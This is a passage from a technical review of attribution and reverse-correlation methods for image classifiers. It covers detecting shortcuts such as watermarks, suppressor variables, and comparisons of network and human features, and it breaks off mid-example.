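The constant shift does not affect methods that add noise to the image. If the base image shifts too, the network's responses and the average of the noise stay the same. Bubbles and RISE are more vulnerable because they multiply the image by a mask. In the encoding from −1 to 0, 0 is white, so the hidden parts of a digit would change from black to white and the network might respond quite differently.

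Deletion tests suit classification images less well, because a classification image describes a pattern rather than the parts of one photograph. A more suitable test adds a faint copy of the pattern to the base image and compares the resulting change in the classifier's score with the change from other patterns of equal strength. Borji and Lin's blending experiment came close to this. Thoret and colleagues compared the maps of sleep-loss classifiers trained on different selections of recordings, which is a stricter check of stability than most tests of saliency maps.

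## Can these methods reveal that a classifier uses a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the classifier is in use, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. Accuracy on test images from the same source doesn't expose a shortcut, because it works on those images too. Many people use attribution maps to find shortcuts, and they trust the maps partly because of one famous success.

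### The horse and the watermark

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image in one long list of numbers and then computes a weighted sum of them. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

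In the LRP maps for the neural network, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, while in those for the Fisher vector classifier, much of it lay in the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures had these notices, and nobody had spotted them in years of using the benchmark.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports that the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the notice. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the label changed from car to horse. Removing the notice hardly changed the neural network's output. The researchers could use the map to decide where to look, but the edits established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the notice, and would have been just as convincing if someone had picked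 that corner by luck.

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the face. Hiding the face was the same kind of test as removing the notice.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The maps may have marked the notice because the classifier used it, or because bright lettering stands out in any such map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent white watermark, made up of a logo and some text, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on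 half of each. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

The table shows how well the networks did on new pictures, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark as a clue | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
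|---|---|---|---|
| A clue to "dog" | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Networks trained with the watermark as a clue to the animal did rely on it. They scored 0.92 while the watermark predicted the animal and 0.79 once it was equally common on cats and dogs. If attribution maps expose shortcuts, they should assign much more importance to the watermark in these networks than in networks trained with it on half the images of each animal.

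Clark and colleagues measured this by dividing the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel anywhere in the picture:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |R_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of $D_w$ watermark pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture, and $|R_i|$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels. In all three groups of networks, the ratio was around 2 for pictures with the watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it. Because the watermark covered 12% of the picture, a ratio of 2 means it received about a quarter of the total absolute attribution.

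The study tested five methods. Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a randomised method related to Integrated Gradients. Each percentage is the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains.

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark a clue in training, or on half of each | Watermark on half of each in training, or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
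| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 54% | 3% | 17% |

The middle column matters for finding shortcuts. Every method gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a clue, but the difference was far too small to notice in a map. The differences in the last column are larger because the methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one.

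A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the clue. The AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer a reliable clue. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. As with the shifted digits, methods that multiply by the input depend on the encoding. A watermark pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.2, so the same sensitivity yields a quarter of the attribution. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the area more importance when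 it had a watermark.

They conclude that the maps reflect conspicuous structure in the test picture far more than what the network has learned. For absolute-valued maps from these methods, the comparison between the networks with and without the clue is strong evidence for this. It fits the earlier finding that a bird's outline can stay visible in a map after the network's weights are randomised. But some features of the design make the general conclusion less secure.

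One is the use of absolute values, which removes the signs of the attributions. Suppose two watermark pixels have attributions of $+3$ and $+3$ for "dog" in a network that uses the watermark, and $+3$ and $-3$ in a network that doesn't. The absolute values add up to 6 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 6 in the first and 0 in the second. A signed total over the watermark might therefore have distinguished the networks, especially for methods that satisfy completeness. The horse maps, by contrast, kept their signs, and the relevance on the copyright notice was positive.

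The networks that had never seen a watermark are also an imperfect comparison. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the pictures had one, and to 0.85 when most of the dog pictures did. The watermark evidently changed their scores, probably towards "cat", so a map that marks it may be faithful even though these networks had learned no shortcut. The networks trained with the watermark on half of the pictures of each animal are a better comparison, because their AUROC was about 0.89 in every test.

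The watermark was also only a moderately strong clue. Networks that learned from it still scored 0.86 without any watermarks, so they must have used the animals as well. A network that relied on the watermark alone might have produced a more distinctive map. Both experiments used small convolutional networks and photographs in two classes, and neither included the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion. Clark and colleagues kept the methods' default settings, partly because these often follow the developers' recommendations and partly to stay consistent with the horse study.

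The horse case offers some evidence that conspicuousness doesn't explain everything, because the neural network's maps did not mark the notice on the same photographs. But the comparison is imperfect, because the researchers used the αβ-rule for the network and mainly the ε-rule for the Fisher vector classifier, and the two rules behaved differently when Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding.

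### Features that only help to remove noise

A classifier can also depend on a feature that is no clue to the label at all. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A disease raises the level of some substance in the body, and the normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. Let $y$ be $+1$ for ill and $-1$ for healthy, and let $d$ be the person's normal level:

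$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The measured level $x_1$ helps predict the disease, but $d$ makes the prediction less accurate. The normal level $x_2$ doesn't predict the disease by itself, but a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ gets $y$ exactly, so the best model has to give weight to $x_2$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

What would reverse correlation find here? With white noise, $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently, and the covariance of each with the output is proportional to $(1, -1)$. This is the template, and it gives the uninformative $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$. The gradient is also $(1, -1)$. Now use real patients as the probes, with equal numbers of ill and healthy people and a variance of 1 for $d$. The output is $y$, so the covariances are

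$$\mathrm{cov}(x_1, y) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(x_2, y) = 0$$

The same model and calculation now give $(1, 0)$. The result differs only because the two features are correlated in patients and uncorrelated in white noise.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew the relevant distinction in 2014, between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights $w$ that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern shows how the signal appears in the data, and for a linear model it is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example,

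$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the formula for reverse correlation with correlated noise. There, the experimenter had introduced the correlations in $\Sigma$, and whitening removed the distortion they caused. When the probes are real data, $\Sigma$ describes correlations that exist in the world, and whitening would turn the pattern $(1, 0)$ back into the filter $(1, -1)$. Whitening is therefore appropriate for questions about the model, but not for questions about how its output relates to the data.

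It would be a mistake to conclude that the pattern is simply the better explanation. Consider a cruder model that ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$:

| Model | White-noise probes (filter) | Real patients as probes (pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ |

Because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, the pattern for the cruder model includes $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is neither informative nor used. The same would happen with the horse pictures. The neural network did not use the copyright notice, but its score for "horse" was high on horse pictures, and a fifth of those had the notice. The score and the notice would therefore be correlated, and a pattern computed from these pictures would wrongly suggest that the network used the shortcut.

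Most attribution methods behave like filters. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a more general version of the example, with noise that is only partly correlated between the features, and found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance. A deletion test would also reward a map for marking $x_2$, because removing $x_2$ changes the output of the model $x_1 - x_2$ from $y$ to $y + d$ and raises its average squared error from 0 to 1.

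Suppressors can also occur in photographs. If a translucent watermark covers part of a dog, a network may need to separate the watermark's brightness from the dog's. This could have raised the watermark's importance in the cat and dog experiment, but the watermark was less important in networks trained with it on half the cat photographs and half the dog photographs than in networks that had never seen it, the opposite of what suppression would produce.

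### What counts as a correct explanation

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue from such examples that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, so nobody can tell whether its output is correct. LIME, for instance, came without a definition of which features it should find. They want researchers to start by asking what someone needs to know and stating it mathematically, and only then to design a method and test it on data where the right answer is known.

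A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a diagnosis rests on something with no biological relevance, and a developer which inputs the model doesn't need. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method can answer all three questions. They also propose a minimum requirement for many purposes, called the statistical association property. Under this requirement, a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the label. Methods that mark $x_2$ as important don't meet it.

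A good reply is that a method may rightly report what a model uses, whether or not it is informative. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly records every patient's normal level as 0. The model then outputs $y + d$ and makes mistakes. An engineer needs to know that the model depends on $x_2$, and an explanation that gave it zero weight would be misleading. The doctor who sees the weight on a sex-specific baseline and concludes that the disease is more common in one sex is wrong, but the weight is correct.

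Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They write that most attribution methods aim to find the features that a model uses, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already distinguished importance as influence on the model from importance as a relation to the label. But Haufe and colleagues question whether $x_1 - x_2$ "uses" $x_2$ at all, since its output is statistically independent of $x_2$. The answer depends on what changes. If a patient had a different normal level, both features would change and the output would stay the same, whereas changing only the recorded value of $x_2$ would change the output. This supports the demand for precise questions, even if one rejects the particular requirement that Haufe and colleagues propose.

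The requirement is too strict for some classifiers. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two pixels is bright, and each pixel is bright half the time, independently of the other. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so the requirement rules out giving credit to either, even though together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that interactions can create information that no variable carries alone.

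Showing that a classifier uses a shortcut requires evidence that the model depends on the feature, that the feature is associated with the label in the training data, and that this association will fail in use. Filters and edited inputs can show whether the model depends on the feature. A statistical test on the data can establish the association with the label and so rule out a pure suppressor. No attribution method can show whether the association will last, because that is a fact about the world. Removing every suspicious feature that a map marks could do harm, because a model that uses sex only to correct a blood measurement may be fairer than one that doesn't use sex.

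### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All of this assumes somebody already suspects a particular feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when nobody does. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

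To make sure that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes, much as the copyright notice was added to the sports car, and counted how often the label switched to the class associated with that feature. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time.

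When the image contained the tag, the maps usually marked it, even for normal networks. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using the similarity measure SSIM. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77. All four attribution methods they tried had trouble with the blurred background, whether or not the network relied on it.

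But SSIM values are hard to interpret. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried the same kind of comparison on simple drawn shapes and found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965, against 1 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people is more direct evidence. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

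| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The warning told people that the network might rely on a spurious signal. Concept scores measure how strongly a named concept, such as stripes, affects the classifier score, so somebody has to think of the concept first. Only people who had both the warning and these scores rejected the shortcut network. SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, lowering the median rating to 3, one point below the median with predictions alone. But a 3 means the reviewer was undecided, and a hospital could easily end up using a classifier with that rating.

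Cardozo and colleagues then asked whether the maps contain evidence that people miss. For each of three planted features, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained another classifier to use the maps to tell the two groups apart. On new networks, this classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class that did not contain the planted feature, it was right at least 84% of the time.

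So the maps contain evidence of the shortcut even when the shortcut isn't in the image. But the classifier that found this evidence had learned from many networks with and without that particular shortcut. Someone auditing a single network for an unknown shortcut has no such examples, and Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the differences the classifier used.

Grouping similar maps is more practical, because a person can then inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced SpRAy, which computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a small grid and groups similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups: one of horses with riders, one of hurdles and other riding scenery, and two of copyright notices, separated into upright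 and wide photographs.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked at maps one by one. The network needed square images, so a program had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually made a strip of plain blue, and the network had learned to use the strip. Changing how the program filled the space strongly affected the network's output. This is a better argument for attribution maps than the horse example, because the shortcut was unsuspected, it was in a neural network, and an edit confirmed it. But it is only one success, and nobody knows how many other shortcuts SpRAy missed.

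None of these tests included reverse correlation, which should have an advantage here. With additive noise, the method averages only the noise and not the base image, so a watermark in the photograph cannot appear in the result just because it is bright. The base image doesn't need to contain the watermark at all. If a network responds to a logo at a fixed place, noise that happens to resemble the logo should shift its answers, and the logo should gradually appear in the classification image. For the 128×128 colour pictures of cats and dogs, the earlier rule of 14 trials per feature gives about 690,000 probes, or fewer if the logo dominates the decision.

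A logo whose position varies between pictures would be much harder to find, because no single pixel consistently counts for or against the label. White noise would also reveal a suppressor as easily as a shortcut. Anyone who found a suspicious shape this way would have to check whether it is associated with the label in the training data, then add it to ordinary photographs and count how many labels change.

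## Can the methods say which property matters, and whether people use it too?

A map of pixels works well when the classifier relies on a copyright notice in the corner of a photograph, because nothing else is in that corner. But most properties of an object occupy the same pixels as other properties. A map that marks a nose, for example, doesn't show whether the classifier uses its width, shape or colour.

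### Two nose classifiers with the same map

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, give an example with two face classifiers. One predicts whether a person has a big nose, and the other whether the nose is pointy. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation marked the nose for both, and the maps were too similar to tell the classifiers apart.

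As with the watermark maps, dropping the signs can cause some of this. Signed maps might differ, but they would show only which pixels have to get lighter or darker. A viewer would still have to work out that these changes together make a nose wider.

Cohen and colleagues distinguished the "pointy nose" and "big nose" classifiers by editing faces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. They changed the list in the direction that lowered one classifier's output, rebuilt the face and gave it to the other classifier. On average, the "big nose" output rose by about 0.09 for every 0.1 that the "pointy nose" output fell. When they lowered the "big nose" output instead, the "pointy nose" output rose by about 0.04 for every 0.1. The two classifiers therefore respond to partly opposite properties in the same place.

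The autoencoder is essential because it keeps the edited images looking like faces. In another test, Cohen and colleagues gave a smile classifier a deliberate flaw by adding 0.3 times the output of a classifier for arched eyebrows. Edits made through the autoencoder changed the eyebrows along with the smile, which exposed the flaw. Edits made directly to the pixels covered the face in small swirls, which changed the output for "smiling" but not the one for "arched eyebrows".

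### Noise in the settings of a face generator

These edits follow a gradient, so they need white-box access. Psychophysicists have a related remedy that needs only responses. They draw faces with a generative model, a program whose settings have known meanings, and add the noise to the settings instead of the pixels. If $G(z)$ is the image that the program draws from settings $z$, the effect of one setting on the classifier score is

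$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial z_k}$$

If $z_k$ is the width of the nose, the sum combines the effects of all the pixels that change when the nose gets wider. The formula that links SmoothGrad to reverse correlation also applies to settings, so an experimenter can estimate the average of this derivative from the scores alone by adding independent Gaussian noise to the settings. Structured noise adds fixed patterns to an image, whereas a generator can also widen a nose that is turned to one side or in shadow.

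Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, based such an experiment on a model derived from 872 scanned faces. The model separates a face's three-dimensional shape from its texture, the colouring of its surface. They used it to generate 26 million images of 2,000 random identities, varying the age (three levels), expression (seven types), viewing angle and lighting. A 10-layer network trained on 60% of the images correctly identified the person in more than 99.9% of the rest.

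They then took two of the identities and made 10,000 versions of each with noise in the shape and 10,000 with noise in the texture. With shape noise, the network still identified every face. With texture noise, its performance dropped by about 55%. Even when the shape noise was five times as large as the variation that defines an identity, and the faces looked grotesque, the network still recognized 97% of the faces for one identity and 94% for the other.

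According to Xu and colleagues, people show the opposite pattern, seeing a slightly different person when the shape changes and the same person when the texture does. But they took this from earlier research and did not give people the network's task. The network also had no option for an unknown person, so it had to assign one of 2,000 names to even a grotesque face. Equal amounts of noise in the shape and texture settings need not be equally visible either, since a change of texture can alter the colour of the whole face while a change of shape mostly moves edges. The experiment clearly shows that the network still recognises these two identities after extreme changes of shape, but it is weaker evidence about how much more texture matters in general.

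The network's preference probably comes from its training. Each identity had its own texture in every training image, so the network could learn the names without relying much on shape.

To find which parts of the face affected the decision, Xu and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$MI(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) - H(S,R)$$

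Here $S$ is the position of one point on the face or the colour of one texture pixel, $R$ is the network's score for the correct identity, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Their estimator converts each quantity to ranks, then to values with a normal distribution. If two single quantities have a correlation of $\rho$ after this conversion, their mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, so a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.21 bits.

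For one identity, the score depended on the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead and on the texture around the mouth. For the other, it depended on the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. These features stayed the same across the five viewing angles. Shape noise never changed the label, but it changed the score, so shape could still appear in the results.

Mutual information can in principle detect any relationship, but this estimator can miss one that isn't steadily rising or falling. If a network responded equally to narrow and wide jaws, the correlation would be zero, much as opposite patterns cancel in a classification image. A second problem is that points on a generated face move together, so some of the marked points may only have moved along with the ones that mattered. Suppose one setting moves a first point by $z$ and a second by $z/2$, and the network uses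 only the first. Both points then have the same mutual information with the score. Analysing the independent settings instead of the points would avoid this second problem.

The same approach can follow a feature through the network. For a hidden layer $L$, Xu and colleagues calculated

$$\mathrm{Red}(S;L;R) = MI(S;L) + MI(S;R) - MI(S;L,R)$$

This gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ if the layer and the response carry the same bit about the jaw, and $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ if the layer carries one bit about the jaw and the response carries one bit about an unrelated feature. Just below the output, the network represented many features of the face, but only some affected the decision.

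### The same experiment on people and networks

Daube et al. used a similar face model to compare networks directly with people. Fourteen people from one university institute judged faces against their memory of four colleagues. On each trial they saw six random faces, picked the one most like a given colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. They did 1,800 trials for each colleague.

The five networks shared most of their design but had different training goals. One learned to place pictures of the same person close together, one to name the person, and one to name the person as well as their age, sex, expression and other properties. The fourth was an autoencoder, and the fifth was a view-invariant autoencoder, which learned to produce a front view of the face whatever the angle of the input. Daube and colleagues took the numbers that made up each network's most compressed internal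 description of the faces and fitted a weighted sum of them to each participant's ratings.

Daube and colleagues defined "the same features" by comparing two predictions of the ratings, one from the network's internal numbers and one from the model's shape settings. They used a refined version of the redundancy measure above to calculate, trial by trial, how much information about the ratings the two predictions shared. The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, followed closely by the ordinary autoencoder, and the networks that predicted better also shared more information with the shape settings. Texture settings did not predict the ratings, whereas texture strongly affected Xu and colleagues' network.

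Daube et al. then used reverse correlation to reconstruct each colleague's face from the ratings and from each network's predictions of them. The faces reconstructed from the view-invariant autoencoder's predictions were closest to those reconstructed from people's ratings. But a simpler method, which compressed the images with principal component analysis, had predicted the ratings almost as well. The two methods differed clearly only on new faces, when twelve other people identified the colleagues from faces that were turned by 30 degrees, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. The simpler method failed to match people's answers when the faces were turned, although it did slightly better than the autoencoders on the aged faces.

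This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that any of the networks decides as people do. The weights came from people's ratings, so the comparison tests whether the features people use are present in a network in an accessible form. A network could contain those features without using them to name a face. The two networks closest to people were also autoencoders, which don't classify. And people differed from one another so consistently that the best models predicted a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. There may therefore be no single human template for a network to match.

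Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, had networks perform the task themselves. They added noise to a face halfway between an average male and an average female face. Sixteen people each judged 1,000 noisy versions, and VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise individuals and then retrained to tell male from female faces, classified 20,000. The variation came from structured noise rather than a generative model, using striped patches at five scales controlled by 4,092 random numbers. The paper calls people and the network similar in the sense that their classification images were correlated.

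The table gives the correlations with the human classification image. AlexNet had learned to recognise objects before its retraining on faces.

| Stripes across the image | Random numbers | VGG-Face | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| All scales | 4,092 | 0.73 | −0.04 |

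VGG-Face agreed with people on the coarse pattern of light and dark, but on finer detail it was hardly closer to them than AlexNet. Too little human data may partly explain this. The human image was computed from 16,000 answers, fewer than four per random number, while the earlier rule requires 14 per number even for a perfectly consistent observer. Comparing one half of the human data with the other would show how much agreement was possible at each scale.

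Song and colleagues concluded that AlexNet relied on completely different information from people, and they attributed this difference to experience with individual faces. A network with VGG-Face's architecture but trained on objects also produced an image unlike the human one, which supports the role of training. The claim about what information AlexNet used is less secure. When the researchers used each classification image as a template on 26,902 real faces, the VGG-Face and human images separated male from female faces well. AlexNet's image separated them poorly and in the wrong direction, although AlexNet itself was 89.3% accurate. The image therefore doesn't explain how AlexNet classifies real faces, and it is a poor basis for deciding whether AlexNet classifies them the way people do.

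For objects other than faces, Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, made images with random amounts of 1,024 features that a network had learned from photographs. They showed the images to people, asked what they saw, and worked out which features were associated with which words. They took the network's three most probable classes as its answers to the same images.

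The features behind a word had an average correlation of 0.56 between two halves of the human data, 0.85 between two halves of the network's data, and 0.48 between people and the network. If random error were the only difference between people and the network, we would expect a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.85} = 0.69$. The observed correlation is about 70% of that, so the two sets of features overlap substantially but differ by more than random error explains.

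### Saliency maps beside eye movements

Comparing a network's saliency map with a record of where people look would be much quicker, but the two come from different measurements. Researchers cannot run most attribution methods on a person, as Daube and colleagues point out, so they compare the network's map with eye movements or with the places that people say are important.

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tracked the eyes of 45 people looking at 420 photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether people's first fixations fell, on average, in the block where Grad-CAM had its maximum. This happened in 11.67% of the photographs for a standard network and 17.14% for vNet, a network designed to resemble the visual system more closely. Chance was 6.25%. But people looked mainly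 at the central blocks, and vNet's maxima were mostly there too. Two observers who each picked one of the four central blocks at random would agree 25% of the time without looking at the photograph, so vNet's advantage may come from a shared preference for the centre.

Resolution also limits the comparison. Eye fixations can land anywhere, but the Grad-CAM maxima of the final layers lay on a grid of 7 by 7 cells for the standard network and 4 by 4 for vNet.

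Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used importance maps from a game called ClickMe, in which players revealed the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. They compared these maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. The best-aligned network reached 38% of the level of agreement between people. The most accurate network, which labelled 85.8% of the photographs correctly, reached only 22%. Among networks more accurate than the best-aligned one, alignment generally fell as accuracy rose. Only 42 of the networks matched people's maps better than a single average ClickMe map applied to every photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the same data and found that the trade-off between accuracy and alignment remained after reducing the maps' resolution 16-fold,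 so fine speckle in the gradients doesn't explain it. However, this later work still compares people's beliefs about importance with a network's sensitivity to small changes.

Fel and colleagues therefore added an experiment that gave people and networks the same images, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels revealed. The 199 people had about half a second to decide whether each image showed an animal. Again, higher accuracy in the networks did not go with more human-like behaviour. This is better evidence than the maps because it compares how people and networks respond to the same images.

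Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline among newer image classifiers. An adversarially trained network matched people best, explaining about 50% of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched them less well. They conclude that the accurate networks use different features from people, such as background textures. That may be right, but adversarial training also makes gradient maps sparser and more stable, so the ranking may partly reflect how readable each network's gradient is.

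Newer studies compare people with vision-language models, which respond to images in words. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four models to describe photographs and compared their attention weights with the eye movements of 49 people. In each model, a convolutional network or a vision transformer processed the image, and a transformer or an LSTM generated the text. An LSTM is an older design that carries a running memory from word to word. The people and models described the scene in one task and what someone in the picture was paying attention to in the other.

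| | Match with gaze, as % of agreement between two people | Patches attended, out of 196 | Correlation between the two tasks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional, LSTM | 89% | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81–83% | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 60–74% | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 47–57% | 121–148 | 0.35 |

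The models that matched people best spread their attention almost evenly over the picture. They could score well because the study used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the patches' weights, not how much they differ. Christian and colleagues add that people have to explore a picture before they know what is worth describing, while a model processes the whole picture at once, so a diffuse map may match the glances people make while exploring.

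The percentages also make the models look better than they are. In the second task, two people's gaze maps had a correlation of only about 0.27, because each person's map contains a lot of random variation. A perfect map of what people have in common would have no such variation, so its correlation with one person's map would be about $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$. The best model's correlation was 0.24, less than half of that.

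Gaze also changes with the task. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma's attention maps during a search had a correlation of 0.63 with the fixations of people searching the same pictures, but only 0.07 with those of people looking around freely. Comparing a model on one task with people on another can therefore make them look unrelated. Even a perfect match would not show that they use the same property, since a person may look at a nose for its width while a network responds to its colour.

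Testing a named property avoids that problem. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared how people and networks perceive texture. It found correlations of 0.96 for the newer models CLIP and DINO-v2 and 0.66 for VGG-19, an older convolutional network. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only about six data points, so the difference between the networks is uncertain.

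### Properties that the generator cannot draw

An experiment with a generative model can reveal only the properties that the model can vary. The face models above combine the shapes and textures of scanned faces, so they cannot produce a watermark. If a network relied on a watermark, the experiment would still produce a clear picture of a jaw or a forehead, with no sign that something was missing. White noise can form any pattern, but it requires far more trials.

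Caplette and Turk-Browne's features cover many kinds of object, but they too limit which images the experiment can reconstruct, and they have no names. The settings of generators that learn from photographs have no names either. *Linking in Style* (2024) connects a classifier's internal features to the settings of StyleGAN-XL, a learned image generator, so that researchers can see what a feature looks like. A person then has to decide which property has changed in the pictures.

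Researchers can also start from the responses and name the properties afterwards. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) extracted the dimensions that best accounted for which objects people and networks treat as similar. People relied mostly on meaning, such as what kind of thing an object is, and networks mostly on visual properties. This approach needs no generator, but the names depend on human judgement, and the properties that make objects seem similar may not be the ones that determine their labels.

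Cohen and colleagues used a learned generator, an autoencoder, to edit a picture of a mallard so that a classifier trained to rely less on the background would give it a lower "waterbird" score. The bird's nostrils shrank. Nobody had listed nostril size as a property to test, but it makes some sense as a cue, because some seabirds have an enlarged gland at the base of the beak for getting rid of salt. However, a mallard isn't one of those seabirds, and the autoencoder was poor at drawing birds, so the nostrils may have shrunk as much because the autoencoder could change them as because the classifier uses them.

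## Can an explanation be used to predict the classifier's behaviour?

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application, and an attribution method assigns the applicant's income a positive contribution to the "will repay" score. The applicant may well conclude that earning more would raise the score. Whether that follows is partly a mathematical question, but it also matters how people interpret the explanation, because a correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't tell from it what the classifier will do.

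### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Take two models with a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. One is a straight line, and the other rises to a peak at 0.75 and then falls:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2x - 4\max(0,\ x - 0.75)$$

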